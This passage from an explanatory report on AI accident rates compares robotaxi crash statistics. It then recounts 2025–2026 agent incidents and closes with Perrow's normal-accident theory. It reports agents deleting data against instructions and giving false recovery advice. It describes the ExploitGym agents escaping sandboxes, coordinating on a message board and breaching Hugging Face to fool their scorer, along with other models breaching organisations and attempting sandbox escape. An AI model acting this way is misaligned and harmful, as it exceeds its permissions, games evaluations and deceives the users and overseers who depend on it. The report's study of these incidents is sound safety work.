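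People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage there.

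A less obvious mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company's records count its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the rate for human-driven vehicles that crashed. For the United States as a whole, that rate is 3.3 per million miles, while the rate of crashes is 1.9.

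Even a careful comparison depends on which drivers are in the baseline. Waymo's benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, which is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace current traffic. A city can't use it to judge whether robotaxis are safer than sober professional drivers, and Waymo says there is no public mileage data for such groups.

#### An independent check

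The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers founded, did its own analysis. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

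Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo now reports there. The two figures cover different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for dense areas may also explain some of the gap.

For the comparison, IIHS had to select the crashes it thought a reasonable person would have reported, which came to 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation switched on. Until a rule change in 2025, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to report their mileage and the others had not volunteered it.

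#### The dispute over Tesla

Tesla's robotaxis are harder to assess, partly because mileage data is missing. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports nine crashes from July to November 2025 in roughly 500,000 miles, or about 18 per million miles. The cars still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Human drivers, by the article's figures, have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes. Tesla's rate is nine times the first figure and 3.6 times the second.

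Both the human rate and the Tesla rate in that comparison are open to question. The human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, or 2 per million, is close to the national figure that counts a two-car collision once. Counting each crashed vehicle instead gives 3.3 per million miles, which would make Tesla's rate about 5.5 times the human one. Tesla's nine crashes also include minor ones. If only 22% were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample, that would leave two, or 4 per million miles, which is roughly the human rate. This estimate is unreliable because the 22% comes from other companies under the older reporting rules, but it shows that much of the apparent gap could come from counting smaller bumps.

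*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, lists 24 crashes of Tesla robotaxis without a safety monitor in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026. That is about 12 per million miles, fewer than Jacobs found with monitors on board, but the monthly count increased from three in early summer to nine in August, and was six in September. Without monthly mileage, it is unclear how much of the increase came from extra driving. A remote human operator was steering in a few of Tesla's crashes, so it is doubtful that these belong in a measure of the software's driving.

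The blog also reports that the share of Full Self-Driving miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% to 42% within a year. Tesla sells this system to ordinary drivers, who must supervise it. City streets are more complicated than highways, so crashes per mile could rise even if the software got no worse. Accident rates for AI agents could rise in the same way if companies moved them from drafting emails to running payments. Rates from different periods are comparable only if the system was used in similar ways in each.

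### Estimating risk without a denominator

Most AI systems have no equivalent of the mileage record. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed a method from epidemiologists, who have long had to judge the course of an outbreak from late and incomplete case reports. They start from incidents in the AI Incident Database and make up to three corrections:

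1. Reporting delay. If half of all incidents usually take more than three months to appear, the model doubles the count for a month that ended three months ago.
2. Exposure. The model divides incidents by some measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. Media attention. The model uses Google searches on the topic to estimate how much of a rise comes from public interest, and removes that part.

The third correction can remove part of a real increase in harm, since such an increase also makes people search more. Abraham and colleagues applied it to deepfakes but judged it unnecessary for vehicles, where bursts of coverage after a fatal crash fade quickly.

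The corrected figures are meant to help experts place each type of incident in one of six phases. In order, the phases are no known cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a persistently high level without effective controls, a persistent but contained level, and rare cases under control. The suggested government response differs by phase, ranging from simple monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. Incidents grow faster than use during rapid expansion, so the scheme is meant to distinguish a rising incident rate from rising use.

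#### Vehicles

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision and their annual mileage. Abraham and colleagues tested the press-based database against these records, using 75 vehicle incidents from the database. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers sorted each series into phases separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

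More than half of the months in the press record had no incidents, so some of this disagreement is random noise from small numbers. Yearly totals across all kinds of AI should vary less. But self-driving cars get more press attention than most AI systems, so if press counts track their incidents this badly, they are unlikely to track incidents in credit scoring or office software any better.

Press-reported incidents stayed flat over the four years for which Abraham and colleagues had mileage data, while incidents per million miles declined. They think the count stays up because cars are driving more, not because they are more dangerous. The decline wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), so a trend at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying rate hadn't changed. Waymo's much larger record is better evidence of an improvement.

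Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine a phase by itself and that experts should interpret its output. They demonstrate this by using press reports to identify events that changed how much driving took place in California, such as the arrival of the company Cruise in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they knew that history beforehand, and they assume that developers rarely make their cars more dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for a company that fears lawsuits and recalls, but it settles in advance whether the rate has risen.

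#### Deepfakes

Deepfake incidents are mostly misuse rather than accidents, but they show how the method works when nobody knows the exposure. Instead of a count of fakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of "stars", or bookmarks, that programmers gave eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Each star loses half its weight after two years.

Reported incidents surged in 2023. After the corrections, the rise begins earlier, in March 2022, and the adjusted level stays above its earlier average for the remaining 43 months of data. Abraham and colleagues call this a persistent problem without effective controls. Their full six-phase rules would have labelled it "mitigated", but they overrode that result because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk structurally.

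The timing held up under different model settings, but this doesn't show that stars measure use. One programmer can bookmark a project and build an app that a million people use to make fakes. Harm per star would then rise sharply even if harm per fake stayed the same. The result is good evidence that reported deepfake harm grew faster than interest in the software, but weak evidence that each use became more dangerous.

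Abraham and colleagues also compare the aftermath of each incident. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after the 2018 death, because one company controlled the fleet and regulators knew whom to contact. But thousands of people had already copied the deepfake software, and no company or regulator could recall it.

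## Accidents with more capable AI agents in 2025 and 2026

Wider use of AI agents produces more accidents even when the agents stay the same. Greater capability is a separate cause if an agent does harm that a weaker one, with the same task and access, would not have done. For example, it might break into a system that would have kept the weaker agent out, or keep working for days after the weaker one had stopped. Capability can also contribute indirectly, because people give capable agents access that they would not have given weaker ones.

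A rough way to judge each accident is by whether an older or simpler program could have done the same damage from the same position, as it could have in several of the best-known cases.

### Accidents in everyday use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software. The agent could change the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, according to his posts on X, but he tried and got it back.

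A badly written script with the same permissions could have deleted the same records, but it wouldn't have given Lemkin plausible but false advice about recovery. If he had believed the agent, he would have permanently lost records that could be recovered.

Two accidents from 2026 involve OpenClaw, a personal agent that people connect to their email and other accounts. According to Atherton's list of new incidents, in February it reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Yue said she had asked it only to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out the instruction to wait.

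The other case did less harm but has more to do with capability. An Australian gym member's agent apparently removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give its own user the place, without the user's knowledge. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the agent later apologised but couldn't put the other person back on the list. The agent worked out by itself how to remove someone, whereas an ordinary booking program would have left the list alone because no programmer would have given it a step for removing other people.

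Some accidents still involve a human decision. Atherton also lists a March 2026 case in which an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorized to see it.

Later in the year, Meta employees complained about Muse, the company's personal agent. Reuters reviewed more than 24 internal posts about things Muse had done unprompted, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Muse reminded one employee to answer a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, but the employee did not recall ever giving it access to other apps. Meta called these isolated incidents and attributed several to hallucination.

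The same article describes a near miss with Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI. At NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, two of these agents tried 31 times in five days to open apps, including email and calendars, on employees' accounts. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. None of the attempts reached any data.

#### One update, every user

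In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users on X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler for about 16 hours. xAI apologised and traced the behaviour to an update of the software and instructions around the underlying language model. The model itself had not changed, but the update had made Grok echo the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

Greater capability therefore can't explain the accident. It spread so widely because everyone who wrote to Grok on X was using the same system. A mistake in a shared update changes the system's behaviour for every user at once, whereas a mistake in one coding agent's session usually harms one customer.

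### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious agent accident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or each other, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

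Through that service, agents left messages for one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe the damage. Agents ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. At OpenAI, heavy agent activity had already knocked out the package service on 4 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data.

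The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness in each exercise. The attack counts as an accident because no person intended the harm, even though many agents had noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports how many agents took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and most never found the improvised message board. About 1,200 used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. A few refused,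 writing that the attack was unethical.

#### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded in August that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they had gathered from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in July, had said that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

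OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, and some agents did start that way. But agents that were only looking for answers would have had reason to stop once they found them, and these agents continued for days when they already had theirs. In November, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* still described a search for answers.

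#### How much of it was capability?

A weaker system could not have done most of this. The agents found and combined flaws that the software's makers did not know about. They also worked as a group, and Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones, even if it had run for a long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the others.

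The training that made the main model involved better at hard tasks also seems to have made it more inclined to cheat at them. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe hidden files, network settings and the limits of tools became more common as the run went on, as did unauthorised messages between agents. Training then reinforced the probing, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model readier to use similar techniques in the July tests.

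The design of the test mattered too. It included 898 exercises, 198 of which (22%) no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable exercises had much less reason to look for a way around them. A company could therefore see far less of this behaviour from equally capable models if it removed the impossible exercises or rewarded agents for reporting them.

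### Other tests that reached real organisations

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). By September it had disclosed four incidents in total. All of them happened during cybersecurity evaluations in which the models had internet access by mistake. The summary below draws on Hindustan Times and, for Mythos 5, on SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

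| Model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system after its attempts to abort had failed | Read a user's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then backed off | Compromised the accounts |
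| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public library | 15 real systems ran the package in about an hour, and the agent entered a security company's infrastructure |

Opus 4.7 seems to have done roughly what its testers asked, but to the wrong company, which is closer to a targeting error than to disobedience. According to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*, the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July relied on basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Criminals have had password-guessing programs for decades, so these breaches are weaker evidence than the Hugging Face incident that more capable agents cause new kinds of accidents.

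Mythos 5 showed more initiative when its setup instructions called for software that didn't exist. It published a malicious package where strangers could install it. A less capable agent would more likely have reported an error and stopped.

In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had entered four Australian government websites, including a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurer. An agent got past the Medicare portal's controls and read non-public files (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). Agents also wrote files into the system. OpenAI apologised to Australia and said it had found no evidence that the agents had accessed medical or criminal records. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had tried to hack other sites,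 including some US government sites.

In October the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, said that several AI developers had reported similar cases to it. During research and evaluation, their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, some of which contained personal or confidential data. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had noticed the access. The agents used exposed credentials and settings. CERT-In said that AI had exploited ordinary weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than human attackers do, but it described no new flaws of the kind that agents found at Hugging Face.

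An agent's capability may matter even when each step leading to an accident is easy. An exposed password in an old code repository is safe as long as nobody finds it. A person looking for something else will read a few files and move on, but an agent can read thousands and try every password it finds.

The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that Google's Gemini agents were involved in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit. This case is harder to classify. It was misuse if a person chose the target, but an accident like the others if the agents chose it.

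OpenAI disclosed a near miss on 18 November. After a context reset removed its earlier conversation, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them and sent nothing. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents.

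### What the British tests measured

Most reports of these cases don't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published two results that do.

In August 2026 the institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that the actions came from agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. Some actions involved manipulating people to get information or access (social engineering).

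Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two, according to Hindustan Times. These counts don't measure how often each model misbehaves, because one run can contain several actions and a single agent could account for many of the 17. A fair comparison would use the share of each model's runs that contained at least one such action.

The institute's other result, from September, comes from a simulation that could not harm any real target. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

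This comparison comes closer than any of the accidents to testing capability separately from use. Both models faced the same simulation, so wider use can't explain why the newer one completed attacks 4.6 times as often. But completing an attack requires both the inclination to attack and the skill to succeed. Suppose both models began an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about one attempt in five while Astra nearly always did. The results would look much the same if Astra were instead far more inclined to attack. Either way, the newer model is more dangerous in that setting, but developers would need to know which explanation is right to decide what to change. OpenAI also trained the two models differently, so capability may not fully explain the gap.

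#### With the safeguards off

Both tests ran without some of the protections that ordinary customers have. Developers put classifiers around their models, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Testers switch these off to see what a model would do if it weren't blocked. The 8% and 29.2% figures are therefore not estimates of how often a customer's agent would attack somebody.

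After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. It found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A 100-fold reduction would bring 29.2% down to about 0.3%, or one run in 340. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI measured the reduction on a different task and reported how far the tendency can fall, not how far it usually does.

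Inside the companies, though, the figures without safeguards are often more relevant. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running without the usual safeguards. A developer that tests a new model this way should expect it to behave more like the models in the institute's tests than like the ones customers use, and has to rely on the sandbox to prevent harm.

### Does reliability keep up with capability?

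Trout and colleagues conclude from published research that AI agents' reliability has not kept pace with their capability. Newer models score better on tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but their consistency, robustness to changes in conditions, and predictability have improved more slowly than their ability to complete difficult tasks. Agents could become more capable without causing more accidents if their reliability improved at the same pace.

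Slower progress on reliability can produce more accidents per task even while the agent makes fewer mistakes per step. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task that agents can complete at about four months, which makes tasks eight times as long after a year. If an agent makes a harmful mistake with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a task of *n* steps is

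1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a coding agent makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 steps and its typical task takes 200 steps, so about 2% of its tasks contain one. A year later, its error rate has halved to one in 20,000 steps, but its typical task takes 1,600 steps, so nearly 8% of its tasks contain a harmful mistake. To keep the figure at 2%, the developer would have had to cut the error rate to an eighth of its original level.

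This agent now causes half as many accidents for the same amount of work, but that doesn't necessarily make each task safer. People often give an instruction and then check the result when the task is done. With longer tasks, someone who used to check every 200 steps now checks every 1,600, so a mistake can do damage for longer before anyone sees it.

Assuming that steps are independent probably overstates the risk of failure in some situations and understates it in others. An agent may notice and correct its own mistake later in a task. But OpenAI found that some agents on the ExploitGym exercises moved to riskier strategies as they reasoned more about a problem, so the later steps of a failing task were more dangerous than the earlier ones.

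### Counting agents that disobey

The Loss of Control Observatory keeps the longest-running public count of agents that act against their users' wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, runs it with funding from AISI. Since November 2025 it has collected posts on X in which people describe an AI system deceiving them, ignoring instructions or getting round a restriction. It includes a case only if there is clear evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the user did not set) or related behaviour.

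The observatory recorded over 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 for the year by the time it published the July figure. The share with more serious consequences also rose, according to a Russian news report, *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026). The OECD's monitor, by contrast, covers the whole July surge in a single incident entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A total that combines different sources could therefore count the same month as 300 events or as one.

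In the 30 days to 7 August there were 11.3 reported cases a day, 8% more than the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. "Almost doubled in a month" makes the trend sound steeper because it measures the rise from June, when reports had fallen by almost half since March and there must have been only five or six a day. If people's use of agents grew by more than 8% between March and August, which seems very likely, then reports per use went down.

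That doesn't show that agents became more obedient. Most of the 2026 reports come from software developers, who have to notice the behaviour, think it worth mentioning and post about it publicly. Someone whose agent repeatedly ignores an instruction may stop reporting it. The observatory says its figures probably understate the problem and depend on how many people use these tools and how willing they are to report.

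The collection is better evidence of what kinds of incidents happen than of how often they happen. Its cases include agents that posed as their own users, or imitated a user's writing style to approve their own actions. Tommy Shaffer-Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argues that these cases contradict a common belief that models misbehave only in tests. The cases also resemble an incident at OpenAI in which an agent paused to consider whether to attack, then went ahead after another agent on the message board told it to.

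### More tests, more disclosure and a few shared mistakes

The apparent sudden rise in accidents in summer and autumn 2026 may be partly due to companies looking harder for incidents and disclosing more of them. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources say that the total includes unsuccessful attempts, that some of the testing was designed to provoke misbehaviour, and that most incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

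Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a behavior that occurs in a small share of them can still occur many times. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of one test whose task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, two million runs would include 30,000 attempts.

The timing of disclosures also makes events look closer together than they were. On 21 July, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic made its first disclosure at the end of the month. But one of Anthropic's cases involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which it released in February, so that breach probably took place months before the public heard of it. The Indian organisations learned of their breaches only because the developers disclosed them. Similar breaches in earlier years could have gone unrecorded, which would make the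 rise since then look steeper than it was.

Such behaviour began before July. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open unauthorised connections to outside computers. The report drew far less attention than it would have eight months later.

A few set-up errors also account for many of the events. Anthropic's four cases share an accidental internet connection, and the 700 agents at Hugging Face share one flawed test environment, so they are not 700 independent accidents. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off. They expect future disclosures to be less severe because controls have improved and because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model.

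Public alarm has also led people to blame AI wrongly for some incidents. In November 2026 Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase suffered disruptions, and the American homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the aviation agency's disruption to a router installation, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a shortage of network capacity. OpenAI has also had to correct its account of the Hugging Face attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on other services, and clarified that Astra was not involved and that incidents at AISI and the security firm Irregular were separate.

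More testing and disclosure explain well why so many cases came to light within a few months, but the cases also required more capable agents. OpenAI's set-up errors were ordinary, and they led to an attack only because its agents were so capable. Had OpenAI made the same errors in 2023, with the same impossible exercises and the same package service, its models of that year would almost certainly have failed the exercises and stopped. They could not have worked for days on end or discovered unknown flaws in another company's servers.

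## Why accident researchers study the system and not only the cause

The attack on Hugging Face required capable agents and several set-up errors at OpenAI. It might not have happened if any one of these had been missing, so it is hard to single one out as the cause. Researchers who study accidents in power plants, aircraft and spacecraft have argued about such cases for decades. Williams and Yampolskiy adopted their idea that safety work should look at system properties.

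### Three Mile Island

Much of the argument began with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In this type of nuclear plant, water carries heat from the reactor core to steam generators, which boil a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the reactor's water at a steady pressure. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes several faults that combined roughly as follows:

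1. Water got through a faulty valve into equipment that purifies the steam generators' supply, and the supply stopped.
2. The backup supply did not get through, because workers had left two valves closed after a routine test. In this design the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in others.
3. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened and stuck open, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. A control-room light indicated that the valve was closed, but it only showed which signal the valve had received.
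4. Emergency pumps began to add water. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, and the pressurizer seemed to be getting too full, which can damage the plant. They cut the emergency flow to about half, and the core overheated.

Investigators disagreed about the cause. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators for cutting the flow. By Perrow's account, the President's commission blamed everyone, but the operators most of all. Consultants to the federal regulator attributed the operators' mistakes to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training.

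An earlier accident suggests that neither the valve nor the operators' decision was enough to cause the meltdown. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow. But their reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged.

Perrow calls Three Mile Island a normal accident, one in which several failures interact in a way that operators can't understand in time to stop the accident. He calls it "normal" because it follows from the way the system is built, so others like it will happen sooner or later, even if they are rare.

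### Coupling and interactive complexity

Perrow developed this into a general theory in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which rests on two system properties. Coupling is how directly and quickly a change in one part of a system affects the others. Interactive complexity is how much the parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee or follow. A summary also titled *Normal Accidents*, from the US government's agency for health care quality (AHRQ), applies both properties to medicine. Many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because a process begun there must be finished within a certain time.

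Perrow placed industries on a chart with these two properties as its axes. One example from each quarter:

| | Simple, predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities |

A dam can fail quickly, but engineers can understand how. A university's departments affect each other in ways nobody fully understands, but a timetable mistake can usually wait until next week. Operators of a nuclear plant have to deal with failures that are both fast and hard to understand.

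Perrow concludes that systems like the nuclear plant will have accidents however well their operators perform. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Its booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The first seal's failure led the second to fail, and having a backup had made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

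Normal accident theory covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself attributed the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the chemical leak at Bhopal to serious management failures, and did not think the technology had made them inevitable. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents. His *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) questions whether even Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example, belongs in that category.

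### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators thought Perrow too pessimistic. They studied organisations that run dangerous technology and rarely have serious accidents, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the electricity grid. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised what these "high reliability organisations" have in common:

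- preoccupation with failure: staff treat a small error as a possible sign of something worse;
- reluctance to simplify: they don't settle for the first convenient explanation;
- sensitivity to operations: managers know what is happening in the day-to-day work;
- commitment to resilience: staff prepare to contain errors they can't prevent;
- deference to expertise: in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank.

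On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and a senior officer watches over them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

#### Central or local control

The two theories differ on who should be in charge. According to a *Book Review* of his work, Perrow thinks complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of control. Operators of a complex system meet situations nobody planned for, so they need the freedom to act at once. In a tightly coupled system, one operator's action quickly affects everyone else's work, so someone has to coordinate the operators centrally. A nuclear plant needs both freedom for operators and central coordination, and Perrow doubts that an organisation can provide both.

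High reliability researchers argue that an organisation can centralise its goals and training while leaving decisions to people on the spot. For example, a sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing without an order because everyone on board already agrees on when to do so.

Leveson and colleagues think this example is an easier case for local control than it looks. The sailor can only stop a landing, and a plane that climbs away over an empty sea is almost always safe. A pilot who does the same at a busy airport may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway, and can't see enough of the traffic to know. Local control works well if there is a safe state that anyone can reach without knowing what the rest of the system is doing. Stopping an AI agent may or may not leave the system in such a state. Halting it while it drafts a report does no damage, but halting it halfway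 through moving a database could leave the records split between two places.

They also object to how the researchers chose their cases. An organisation's good record doesn't prove that its habits produced it, and these organisations had other advantages. Their technology changed slowly, they understood it almost completely, and safety was often nearly their whole purpose. La Porte and his colleagues observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company that has to release a new product every few months wouldn't have those conditions even if it copied the five traits.

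### How safe organisations drift

In 2009, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed that the two theories describe the same organisation at different times. Williams and Yampolskiy rely on this reconciliation and explain how it works.

The argument starts from the Swiss cheese model, a common picture of layered defences. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are holes that move and change size. An accident happens when a hole in every slice lines up. Given unlimited time, the holes are bound to line up, but Shrivastava and colleagues consider this unimportant in practice if it would take longer than the system's working life.

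In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when the holes in every layer of defence line up, and this becomes much more likely as the holes grow. Suppose a system has four independent defences and each is down 10% of the time. All four are down together 0.01% of the time. If each is down 30% of the time, all four are down together 0.81% of the time, so tripling the downtime of each defence makes a joint failure 81 times as likely. In real organisations the risk can rise further, because the same deadline or budget cut may weaken several defences at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the model for treating failures as random when the structure of the system helps to produce them.

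The holes grow through what Scott Snook, who studied accidents with this in mind, called practical drift, in which people's everyday work slowly departs from the written procedure. The online retailer with the coding agent could drift like this:

1. The company requires a second engineer to approve every deletion, and at first everyone complies. High reliability theory describes this period well.
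2. Months pass without a problem. One team approves deletions in batches, and another lets the agent approve its own at night. Each shortcut saves time and does no harm, because the teams' systems rarely affect each other.
3. A supplier fails, and the company has to move its orders, payments and stock records to a new server within an hour. Each team assumes that the others still follow the written procedure. Nobody can now follow how the changes interact, and the agent deletes records that the payment system still needs.

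In the emergency, teams that have got used to working separately suddenly have to coordinate tightly. The company then faces Perrow's conflict between local and central control again, and it may have a normal accident.

Perrow rejected the reconciliation. The rejoinder to him, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), reports that he held that complexity and coupling do not depend on time, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high reliability practices. He is clearly right about some kinds of coupling. A steam generator that boils dry in two minutes will do so however carefully the staff follow the manual. But the retailer's coupling depends largely on permissions and approvals, which an engineer can change in an afternoon.

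The reconciliation also makes high reliability theory difficult to refute. If a safe organisation has an accident, the theory's supporters can say the organisation had already drifted and no longer counted as a high reliability organisation. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure drift before the accident.

#### When deviation becomes normal

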